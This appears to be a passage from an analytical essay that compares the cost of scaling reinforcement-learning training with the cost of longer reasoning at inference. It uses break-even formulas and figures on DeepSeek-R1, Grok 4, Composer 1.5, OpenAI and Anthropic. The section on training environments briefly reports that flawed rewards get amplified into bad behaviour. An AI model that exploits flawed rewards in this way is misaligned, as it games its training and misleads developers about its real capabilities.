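| 1 (parity) | 5.5 times | $900 million | $60 million |
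| 10 | 9.2 times | $9 billion | $600 million |

The factor in the second column climbs steeply around parity, where RL compute equals pretraining compute, and then levels off just below 10, because by then RL makes up almost all of the total cost. The price of a point, by contrast, rises tenfold with every row, both before and after parity.

The formula also assumes that the developer paid for the pretraining. A company that downloads an open model pays nothing for $P$, so RL is its whole training bill, and a tenfold increase in RL multiplies that bill by ten.

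### Ord's "good deal" and where it ends

Ord uses this arithmetic to explain why RL looked attractive at first. If o1's RL brought total training compute to 1.01 times the pretraining compute, and o3's brought it to 1.1 times, then OpenAI got a tenfold increase in RL compute by raising its training costs about 9%. By Ord's exchange rate, getting the same gain from inference would have meant making the reasoning three times as long, which would have tripled the cost of running the model. Ord calls the RL "a great deal" for a company with as many users as OpenAI.

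The figures of 1.01 and 1.1 are illustrative, since OpenAI has never published the real ones. Ord relies on a widespread belief that even o3's RL took much less than the roughly $10^{25}$ operations of pretraining. In a 2025 article on compute thresholds, Epoch AI gives a looser bound, estimating that o1's reasoning training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. If the figure was close to 10%, then o3's RL, at ten times o1's, used nearly as much compute as pretraining, and the step from o1 to o3 multiplied total training compute by about 1.8 instead of 1.09.

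OpenAI made large gains with that small addition. GPT-4o solved 48% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, and o1 solved 77% at its highest reasoning setting. On the hardest level of a standard mathematics test, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI argues that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed the scores very little. However, it is only a best guess that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and the o1 scores also depend on long chains of thought.

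Ord argues that scaling RL becomes much more expensive once RL uses as much compute as pre-training. A tenfold increase in RL from that parity point multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and the next one multiplies it by more than 9. In November 2025, he estimated that companies had scaled RL up about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would multiply those costs by about a million, or half a million if calculated from parity. He thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were still a little short of parity, with room for another jump or two in reasoning ability before scaling RL became expensive.

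Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, RL would go from 1% of pretraining compute to parity in 7 to 14 months. Beyond parity, RL makes up most of the training budget, so it can't keep growing faster than the budget as a whole.

At parity, RL stops being nearly free, in that the next step is no longer a minor part of the training bill. But whether longer reasoning is the better purchase depends on how the RL budget compares with lifetime inference spending, and $P$ doesn't enter that comparison. A developer that spends $100 million on pretraining, $100 million on RL and $1 billion on lifetime inference is exactly at parity. A tenfold increase in RL would cost it $900 million, while the same 15 points from longer reasoning would cost $2.16 billion.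 Ord called early RL a great deal because of the size of the inference bill, and that reason can still hold after parity.

### DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 and Composer 1.5

DeepSeek has published the cost of its RL. Its paper on R1 in *Nature* (September 2025) reports 101,000 hours of chip time for R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, and another 41,000 hours for the RL of R1 itself. At a rent of $2 an hour, that is $284,000. Pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3, had taken 2.66 million hours, or $5.3 million at the same rent, so RL cost about 5% as much as pretraining. Ten times as much RL would have added $2.6 million and made the total about 1.5 times as large.

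These hours don't fit Epoch AI's article, which puts the RL compute of R1-Zero alone at a fifth of its base model's pretraining compute. Measured in chip-hours, R1-Zero's RL took under 4% as much as pretraining. For both figures to be right, each chip would have had to do about five times as many useful operations per hour in RL as in pretraining, and chips normally do fewer in RL. The hours are the better guide because DeepSeek measured them and they can be converted into money without estimating how heavily the chips were used.

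Over its first 8,000 steps of RL, R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on the 2024 AIME, at a training cost of no more than about $3,300 per point. None of the frontier companies' published figures come near that price. R1-Zero's price shows how cheap the first gains from RL can be when a good base model already exists, but it excludes the cost of the longer responses that came with the training.

The evidence on Grok 4 is much weaker because it comes from a chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video rather than a budget. The chart compared pretraining and RL compute, and Ord reads it as suggesting that the two had become about equal. Grok 4 was a frontier model with a pretraining run far larger than DeepSeek's, so parity would imply an RL budget many times the size of R1's. If Ord's reading is right, the next tenfold increase in RL compute would have multiplied xAI's total training compute by 5.5.

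Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported in early 2026 that RL for Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining. Composer 1.5 used the same pretrained model as the first Composer, with RL scaled up 20 times. RL compute for the first Composer must therefore have been at least 5% of pretraining compute. If it was 5%, the 20-fold increase raised total training compute about 1.9 times. Another 20-fold increase would raise the total at least 10.5 times.

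Cursor's decision doesn't contradict Ord's warning, because the ratio of RL to pretraining compute doesn't determine how much the RL costs. RL that uses as much compute as a small model's pretraining may cost a few million dollars. A tenfold increase from that amount can be easy to justify for a company whose customers run the model all day.

| Case | RL as a fraction of pretraining | Effect of a tenfold RL increase on the total |
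|---|---|---|
| o1, Ord's example | 0.01 | 1.09 times |
| DeepSeek-R1, by chip time | 0.05 | 1.5 times |
| Grok 4, from the launch chart | About 1 | About 5.5 times |
| Composer 1.5 | Above 1 | More than 5.5 times |

### From operations to dollars

All of these ratios except DeepSeek's count compute, and the same amount of compute costs more in RL. Denain and Wu (2026) give the prices behind the Epoch AI method already described in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They assume a chip that has a peak speed of $9.89\times10^{14}$ operations per second and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At the midpoint of $2.25 an hour, $10^{25}$ operations of pretraining cost about $25 million if chips run at 25% of peak speed. The same number of operations in RL costs about $51 million if chips run at 12.5% of peak speed.

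Even the factor of two may be too low. The study's appendix, which describes the simulation behind the results, puts RL at only 1–10% of peak speed, a lower range than in the main text. At the middle of the appendix's range, $10^{25}$ operations of RL cost about $115 million, 4.5 times as much as pretraining. The study doesn't explain the difference between the two ranges, so the price of an RL operation is uncertain by more than a factor of two, even without any disagreement about rents.

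Spending on RL therefore equals spending on pretraining well before the two use equal numbers of operations, when RL uses about 22% to 50% as many operations as pretraining. Once the operations are equal, the developer is spending two to 4.5 times as much money on RL as on pretraining. The next tenfold increase in RL then multiplies the total bill by 7 to 8.4, compared with 5.5 when counting operations.

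Ord's account of o3 still easily holds after these corrections. With $10^{25}$ operations of pretraining and his assumed ratios, going from o1's RL to o3's would have taken $9\times10^{23}$ extra operations, costing $5 million to $10 million. If o1's RL used 10% as much compute as pretraining instead of 1%, the step would have cost $46 million to $104 million. OpenAI may have paid different prices for compute, but even at $104 million, RL was cheaper than longer reasoning if OpenAI expected to spend more than about $48 million running the model over its lifetime.

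### Tasks, graders and environments

RL also needs environments to train in. For an agent, an environment is a simulated workplace or piece of software with tools, a task to complete and a way of scoring the result. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to a Chinese report on the company's disclosures, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). According to the same report, if the reward in one environment has a flaw, intensive training amplifies the bad behavior that the flaw rewards. Checking an environment is therefore part of its cost.

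Some of this work uses compute that a count of RL operations can miss. Epoch AI's article on thresholds cites Kimi K2, whose developer used models to write entire environments, including the tools, tasks and scoring rubrics. Training a reward model, a separate model that grades attempts when no simple program can, may require generating millions of responses first. Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, which Epoch AI considers an extreme case.

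If $E$ is the cost of the new tasks and graders that a larger run needs, the price of the step becomes

$$(k-1)R + E.$$

If a tenfold increase needs 5,000 new environments at an illustrative $2,000 each, they would cost $10 million. That would double or triple the price of the step from o1 to o3 in Ord's example, but add about 1% to a $900 million step. Environment costs therefore weaken the case for RL most at small budgets, where RL otherwise looks cheapest. They can also matter at large budgets if the developer has to replace easy tasks with ones that take an expert days to write, because $E$ then grows with the run.

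### Research that never reaches a released model

The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of a developer's research spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that final runs took 9.6% of it. The rest went to experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, 22.6% of it on final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs.

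OpenAI spent just under $500 million on final training runs in 2024. That total covers pretraining and RL for every model it released from that year's work, so the RL for any one model must have cost less, probably far less.

The study measures spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the share of final runs would be higher if it were counted in operations. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which took about 40% of its final-run compute. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares. Denain and Wu call that a lower bound because they couldn't remove the research behind those models from the total.

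It is hard to say how much of the cost of experiments belongs in the price of a tenfold RL increase, and the answer can change the result of the comparison. If every dollar spent on a final run required its usual share of experiments, each dollar of final-run RL at OpenAI would cost $10.40 in total, and the break-even point for a tenfold step would fall from 24% of lifetime inference spending to a little over 2%. At the other extreme, if the developer already has a method that works and only runs it for longer, the experiments add nothing to the price.

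The right amount of experiment spending to count is whatever the developer would save by not taking the step. This excludes experiments it has already paid for and those it would run anyway for other models. A 20-fold increase on an unchanged base model, like Cursor's, might need fairly few new experiments, while a first attempt to train agents on week-long tasks would need many. Followers may also need fewer than leaders, because they can copy methods that others have tested. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's isn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

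### What the loss figures add

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released data that allow a rough comparison between spending on RL and spending on pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A lower loss means better prediction of text, and Kaplan stresses that RL does not affect it. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training, as Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

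Anthropic then compared OpenAI's losses with capability scores from its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and 机器之心 report the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Gain over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 15.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 22 |
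| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 10 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost equally good pretraining, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, which had much more pretraining, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Kaplan concludes that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". The figures suggest that OpenAI got more for its money from reasoning models than from a bigger pretraining run, but how much more depends on two budgets it hasn't published.

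The next table covers the pretraining of GPT-4.5 and the RL of o3, with a low and a high value for each. The RL of o3 could have used anywhere from a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute to an equal amount. The table assumes that an operation costs twice as much in RL as in pretraining.

| GPT-4.5's pretraining cost | o3's RL compute | Training cost per point, GPT-4.5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
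| 10 times GPT-4o's | 0.1 of GPT-4o's pretraining | 99 times as high |
| 10 times | Equal to it | 10 times as high |
| 2 times | 0.1 of it | 11 times as high |
| 2 times | Equal to it | 1.1 times as high |

In the first row, for example, GPT-4.5 cost an extra $9P$ for 10 points, or $0.9P$ per point, where $P$ is the cost of pretraining GPT-4o. The RL for o3 cost $0.2P$ for 22 points, or about $0.009P$ per point. RL costs less per point in all four rows, and its advantage nearly disappears only when both assumptions are unfavorable to it. A doubling from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 is implausibly small, since OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as a major step up in scale.

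These figures cover only training costs, which makes o3 look more cost-effective than it is. Like o1, it reasons for much longer than GPT-4o, so some of the 22 points come from extra inference. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to RL, which is fair if that includes the gain from RL making long reasoning useful. GPT-4.5 also costs more to run because it is larger.

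Anthropic's models show the same pattern at equal loss. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all had a pretraining loss of 0.279 (measured on Anthropic's own data, so not comparable with OpenAI's), and they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Only 3.7 was a reasoning model. Work after pretraining can raise capabilities without long chains of thought, as it did slightly from 3.5 to 3.6, but that gain of 2.9 points was much smaller than the 7.6 points from 3.6 to 3.7.

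### The next tenfold increase compared with more pretraining

The average RL compute per point of o3's gain is a poor guide to what further points will require, because most of the gain came at the beginning. Going from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points, and going from o1 to o3, with about ten times as much RL, added another 6.5. On Ord's assumed ratios, the first step used RL compute equal to 1% of pretraining compute and the second used another 9%, so each point took about 21 times as much compute in the second step.

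If each further tenfold increase in RL also brings 6.5 points, the same rule that compared RL with inference can compare it with pretraining. Assume again that GPT-4.5 cost ten times as much to pretrain as GPT-4o, so that pretraining brings 10 points per tenfold increase. The next dollar then does equally well in either place when

$$\frac{6.5}{R}=\frac{10}{P}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = 0.65\,P.$$

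RL yields more per dollar than pretraining until the RL budget passes that level. If GPT-4.5 cost only twice as much as GPT-4o, its 10-point gain implies a pretraining slope of 33 points per tenfold increase, and the break-even RL budget falls to about $0.2P$. Excluding the part of the 6.5 points that came from longer reasoning would lower it further.

That gives Ord's choice of parity some support from data he didn't have. On these figures, RL stops being the better use of training money somewhat before the RL and pretraining budgets are equal. The comparison doesn't show whether either kind of training is worth more than longer reasoning. It also treats pretraining and RL as separate, although in the chess experiments, better pretraining made RL more productive. A dollar of pretraining may be worth more than GPT-4.5's score suggests, since OpenAI released that model without reasoning training.

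OpenAI's later history loosely fits this picture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, and Cotra and Denain estimate that since early 2026 it has fallen about seven times as fast as before. A company that had already made the cheapest RL gains would have good reason to return to pretraining at about this time.

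But a falling loss doesn't have to mean more spending on pretraining. Better algorithms lower it too, and Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. OpenAI also concedes that its measurements used only a small amount of held-out data, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that but can't rule it out. The gap of 0.002 between o1 and o3 is best read as no difference.

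Data from outside the companies support the same conclusion but don't prove it. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the public version of the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But the estimated turning point comes five months before OpenAI announced o1, so either the date is imprecise or something else had already started to speed up progress.

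### A ceiling from Anthropic

Kaplan's post also gives the most useful limit on recent budgets. According to the post, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took considerably less. Outside estimates had usually been higher. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, made the same statement on social media and then clarified that the figure includes RL. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

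A model's total training compute limits how much of it could have been RL, but doesn't give the exact amount. The table below shows what the next tenfold increase in RL would cost for a model right at the limit of $10^{26}$ operations. It uses a price of $51 million per $10^{25}$ operations, which assumes the hardware runs at 12.5% of its peak speed.

| RL as a fraction of pretraining compute | RL budget | Price of a tenfold RL increase | Operations after the increase |
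|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $46 million | $410 million | $1.8\times10^{26}$ |
| 1 | $250 million | $2.3 billion | $5.5\times10^{26}$ |
| 10 | $460 million | $4.1 billion | $9.2\times10^{26}$ |

A model well below the limit would have proportionally lower costs in every row, and newer chips that do more operations per dollar would reduce those costs further. The lower speeds in Denain and Wu's appendix would more than double the costs. The prices also exclude new environments and experiments, which may account for much of the spending. Kaplan nonetheless calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and 机器之心 lists experiments, synthetic data and RL among its uses.

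The ratio of RL to pretraining matters less here than in Ord's example. With the total fixed, going from a tenth of pretraining to ten times pretraining changes the ratio a hundredfold but the price of the next RL step only tenfold. The RL step is cheaper than longer reasoning if lifetime inference spending is above about $190 million for a model in the first row, $1.1 billion in the second, and $1.9 billion in the third.

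## Pricing the same gain in inference

Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer, so the total cost of a gain from inference depends on how much people will use the model. A developer has to forecast that usage before it can compare the cost of inference with that of RL.

### The break-even number of queries

Let $c$ be the present cost of an average query and $N$ the number of queries the model will answer before its retirement. A gain of 15 points costs either a single payment of $9R$ for a tenfold RL increase or, with reasoning 3.16 times as long, an extra $2.16c$ on every query. The two cost the same when

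$$2.16\,c\,N = 9R, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{9R}{2.16\,c}.$$

Above that number of queries, RL is cheaper than longer reasoning. Since $cN$ is lifetime inference spending, this is the earlier break-even formula with usage written out.

Suppose a query costs 5 cents and the developer has spent $10 million on RL so far. The next tenfold increase in RL costs $90 million, while getting the same gain from longer reasoning adds 10.8 cents to the cost of each query at any volume. The two options break even at about 830 million queries. The RL increase costs $90 per query if it is spread over a million queries, and less than a tenth of a cent per query if it is spread over 100 billion. If the developer had already spent $1 billion on RL, the break-even point would rise to 83 billion queries.

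| RL budget now | Break-even at $0.005 a query | At $0.05 | At $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 8.3 billion | 830 million | 8.3 million |
| $100 million | 83 billion | 8.3 billion | 83 million |
| $1 billion | 830 billion | 83 billion | 830 million |

OpenAI put ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025. A cost of 5 cents is far too high for an average message, because a year of messages would then come to about $46 billion, and OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute for all purposes in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At 5 cents, ChatGPT would pass the break-even points of 830 million queries in eight hours and 83 billion in 33 days, and RL would look like the better purchase even from a budget of $1 billion. At half a cent, the break-even point for a $1 billion RL budget is 830 billion messages, or about eleven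 months of traffic. If OpenAI replaced the model sooner, longer reasoning would have been cheaper.

### Which queries, and whose money

The formula assumes that every query gets the longer reasoning. Most queries don't need it, and a provider that can recognize the hard ones can save a lot by lengthening the reasoning only for those. Suppose one query in ten is hard and already costs five times as much as an easy one. Hard queries then account for 36% of inference spending, and the RL budget at which the two options cost the same falls from 24% of lifetime inference spending to about 9%. The saving is smaller if the provider often misjudges which queries are hard.

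Some of a query's cost doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning. If a user uploads a long contract and asks about one clause, much of the compute goes into reading the contract. When reading accounts for 40% of a 5-cent query, reasoning 3.16 times as long adds 6.5 cents, compared with 10.8 if the whole 5 cents went to reasoning, and the break-even number of queries rises by two thirds.

The right value of $c$ also depends on who is deciding. A developer should use its own cost of serving a query, and a customer should use the price. Epoch AI considers gross margins of 40% to 80% when it estimates Anthropic's cloud revenue. At those margins, a query priced at 5 cents costs the provider 1 to 3 cents, so a developer that used the price in the formula would get a break-even number that is too low by a factor of 1.7 to 5. A developer that charges by the token can pass the cost of longer reasoning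 on to its customers, and may earn more from it, but one that charges a flat monthly subscription has to cover that cost from the same revenue.

Sometimes the cloud provider pays for inference compute instead of the model's developer. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only a fifth of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud and didn't pay for the compute, so longer reasoning there raised Microsoft's costs but not OpenAI's. Anthropic counts all the revenue as its own when Amazon, Google or Microsoft runs Claude for their cloud customers, and it bears the cost of the compute. The same increase in reasoning could therefore look expensive to Anthropic and free to OpenAI, even if their models and users were identical.

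A model's lifetime matters because the developer has to recover the cost of RL before the next model arrives. A model must answer 114 million queries a day to reach 83 billion in two years, or about 460 million a day to get there in six months. Part of the RL work may carry over to the next model, since a developer can reuse the training tasks and some of the methods, but a new pretrained model generally needs its own RL run.

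The compute bill also leaves out the time people spend waiting. If an answer takes 30 seconds, one with 3.16 times as much reasoning takes about 95 seconds. For someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, the extra 65 seconds cost $1.08, ten times the cost of the extra compute on a 5-cent query. This favors RL when a person is waiting, but hardly matters for an agent that works overnight. When agents reread a long record of their own work, the wait can grow faster than the record. In tests listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the time before the first token rose with the square of the context length for GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. A provider can avoid much of the delay by running several attempts in parallel, but in OpenAI's figures for o1, this brought a much smaller gain than longer chains of thought. RL also involves a delay, because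 nobody benefits until the training run ends, whereas a provider can lengthen the reasoning the same day.

### A laboratory and a researcher

Many buyers can't choose RL because they use a model through a company's interface and can't access its parameters. Suppose a researcher has a thousand hard questions, and a laboratory has a billion users who each ask one question a day for a year. Both want 15 more points, both face the same curves, and the model's RL budget so far is $100 million.

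| | Laboratory | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | 365 billion | 1,000 |
| Present cost per query | $0.005 | $0.05 |
| Present inference bill | $1.8 billion | $50 |
| Extra cost of longer reasoning | $3.9 billion | $108 |
| Extra cost of a tenfold RL increase | $900 million | $900 million |

The laboratory should pay for more RL and the researcher for longer reasoning, because the laboratory needs the same gain on far more queries.

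The researcher could instead download an open model and train that. Ten times as much RL as DeepSeek reported for R1 would add about $2.6 million, excluding the cost of tasks and of engineers who know how to run it. With a thousand questions, this is cheaper than longer reasoning only if each question already costs more than about $1,180. Questions rarely cost that much, but the expensive version of o3 used about $3,000 of compute per ARC-AGI puzzle. At that price, RL would be worth considering for a thousand puzzles, because the break-even point depends on the total bill, which can be as large for a few very expensive queries as for millions of cheap ones.

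Many small buyers together can also justify an RL run that none of them would pay for alone. If a million researchers each had a thousand 5-cent questions, they would spend an extra $108 million in total to get the same gain from longer reasoning. Raising a $10 million RL budget tenfold would cost an extra $90 million. A laboratory can pay that once and recover it from all of them, which is a large part of why developers train models for general use.

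### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute

A laboratory's serving costs are easier to find than its RL budget, because companies preparing to sell shares have to describe their costs. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and that Anthropic estimated less than a third of it went to serving customers. Serving therefore cost less than $3 billion in six months, across all its models.

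That limits the inference bill of any one model. If a model used half of Anthropic's serving compute for six months and was then retired, its lifetime inference spending was at most about $1.5 billion. For a model at Anthropic's limit of $10^{26}$ training operations, that would make a tenfold RL increase cheaper than longer reasoning if RL had used a tenth as much compute as pretraining. If RL and pretraining had used equal compute, the threshold was $1.1 billion, so the RL increase could still be cheaper, but only if actual inference spending was close to the maximum. If RL had used ten times as much compute as pretraining, longer reasoning would be cheaper.

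These sums are growing fast enough to change the answer within a model's lifetime. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. If spending on serving grows as fast as total spending, a developer that bases its decision on last year's inference bill will spend too little on RL.

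Most of Anthropic's reported $6.8 billion of cloud compute in 2025 also went to research and training. Epoch AI estimates that Claude on other companies' clouds brought in 20–25% of inference revenue and used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. If compute was proportional to revenue, all of Anthropic's serving would have used 40–50% of its compute that year. A fall from that share to less than a third in early 2026 would mean research spending grew faster than spending on serving, but the 2025 estimate is too rough to establish that.

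OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu put its research compute that year at about $5 billion. That leaves roughly $1.8 billion, or a quarter, for serving, although the two figures come from different sources and may not cover the same things. By 2025 its compute bill had grown to $16.3 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, puts its total spending that year at $34 billion, against revenue of $13 billion, so compute was a little under half of the total.

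Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives a snapshot of the company's own activities, with compute allocation as one of three measures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, and research driven by AI took about 12%. These are shares of research compute, not of the whole compute bill, and neither measures RL. To the extent that the 12% comes from Claude working as a research agent, longer chains of thought would raise the cost of that research too, so the company should include it in the inference bill even though no customer is involved.

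Ord wrote in October 2025 that frontier developers already spent more on deploying their models than they had on training them. Most research compute goes to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, so the filing is weaker evidence against his claim than it looks. If Anthropic spent about $6 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026 and final runs took 10–23% of it, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, then its final runs cost between $0.6 billion and $1.4 billion, and serving may well have cost more.

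### The dispute over whether inference costs last

Ord objects that a company relying on inference can't recover the cost by gaining customers, since new customers add costs at the same rate. It would have to charge more per query, and Ord doubts that people will pay the higher price.

In the comments under his essay, Ord estimates what this would cost consumers. Many pay about $20 a month, or somewhat under $1 a day. If a GPT-sized improvement took 1,000 times more inference, they would have to pay about $1,000 a day. Ord thinks $10 a day is near the limit for most people, since that is already more per year than they spend on a computer and a phone. Someone who valued AI as much as a car might pay $30. This leaves room for roughly one tenfold increase in inference per query. After that, inference per query could grow only as fast as efficiency improves, which he puts at half an order of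 magnitude a year. He says some industrial users, such as programmers, might pay far more, but he is skeptical.

A commenter replied that people would pay more because the models would do more. If RL and longer reasoning let a model finish a week-long task instead of an hour-long one, the customer is buying more valuable work and would compare its price with the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. I find that convincing for work with a clear market price, such as programming, but much less so for a subscription that someone uses to plan meals. Ord's calculation and the break-even formula both hold the number and kind of queries fixed.

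In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that the cost of inference recurs with every use, but argues that the cost of any fixed level of capability falls too fast for this to remain a burden. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the dollar cost fell only about threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability generally falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first becomes able to do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

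In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a faster decline. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. Roodman and Bye (2026) explain the method in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, Epoch AI found the lowest cost of reaching a given score at each point in time, then measured how fast that cost fell. In their main example, o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 per question. Within 18 months, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004, more than 700 times less.

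The price of reaching a given score falls most slowly on games, by 7- to 10-fold a year, and fastest on mathematics, by 16- to 19-fold. The decline is steepest just after a model first reaches the score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early decline comes from shrinking profit margins, and providers' costs fall more slowly than their prices.

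Other measurements give very different rates:

| Source | What it tracks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 13-fold fall per year |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold fall per year |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Posted prices at constant capability | About 2-fold fall per year |
| Zhu, same models over time | Posted prices of existing models | About 10% fall per year |
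| Zhu, per completed task | What the buyer pays for finished work | No further fall |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) uses benchmark prices from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, and notes that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combines 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores. The buyer's price per task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than the price per token fell.

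Zhu's twofold fall and Roodman's 13-fold one probably differ largely because they measure different things. Roodman follows the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu's index follows prices across the market, where many people still pay for models that are no longer the cheapest. Benchmarks are another source of error. When Zhu left out the ones flagged for contamination (test questions that may have leaked into training data), the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly rate moved by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the quality-adjusted fall.

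On FrontierMath, the measured rate of cost decline depends heavily on the dates compared. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) describes Epoch AI's cost results on the benchmark as almost flat between 2025 and 2026, then dropping sharply in the middle of 2026. The February comparison found a threefold fall within 2025. When costs fall in jumps, comparisons of two models can give very different rates, depending on whether a jump lies between them. Prices also reflect how much money investors are willing to lose, and OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025.

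Ord and Epoch AI are partly talking about different customers. As Epoch AI argues, people who need last year's level of performance will soon get it for much less, but those who always want the best model will keep paying for long reasoning at the frontier. Zhu's figures per task fit Ord's view of how the second group's bills will change. Epoch AI adds that very small models may never be able to do some agentic work, and that cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in actual use.

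The break-even calculation depends on the cost of serving the model the developer is about to improve. A 13-fold fall is the wrong forecast for that cost, because most of the fall comes from replacing one model with another. Zhu's figure for existing models suggests that $c$ changes little once a model is on sale, as far as posted prices reflect costs.

### Better training inside the falling price

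Part of the fall in inference prices comes from RL training. After a tenfold increase in RL, a model can reach its old score with about a third of the reasoning, as o3 did relative to o1. A query that cost 5 cents now costs 1.6 cents for an answer of the same quality. An index that tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score records this as cheaper inference, even though the saving came from the developer's spending on training.

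Anyone who then compares RL with inference can easily credit RL's saving to inference. If they count the $9R$ as a cost of RL but treat the saving as a natural fall in the price of inference, RL seems to have brought very little. The correct baseline is what the old score would have cost without the extra RL, which is still 5 cents, minus whatever better chips and software would have saved anyway.

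A developer can also buy RL purely for this saving, without wanting a higher score. Shorter reasoning saves $0.68c$ per query, so the RL pays for itself when

$$N = \frac{9R}{0.68\,c}.$$

With an RL budget of $10 million and 5-cent queries, using RL to save money breaks even at about 2.6 billion queries. That is three times as many as when the aim is a higher score, because cutting a bill to a third saves less than tripling it would cost. RL used this way pays for itself when its budget is below about 8% of lifetime inference spending.

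Several of the reasons Epoch AI lists for the falling cost are changes in training. Developers train small models on the reasoning of large ones, and they train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the FrontierMath comparison, the number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6 while the cost fell by a factor of only 3, so the average price of a token must have nearly tripled, and the whole saving came from the model needing fewer tokens. Epoch AI's comparison doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of better pretraining or a larger model.

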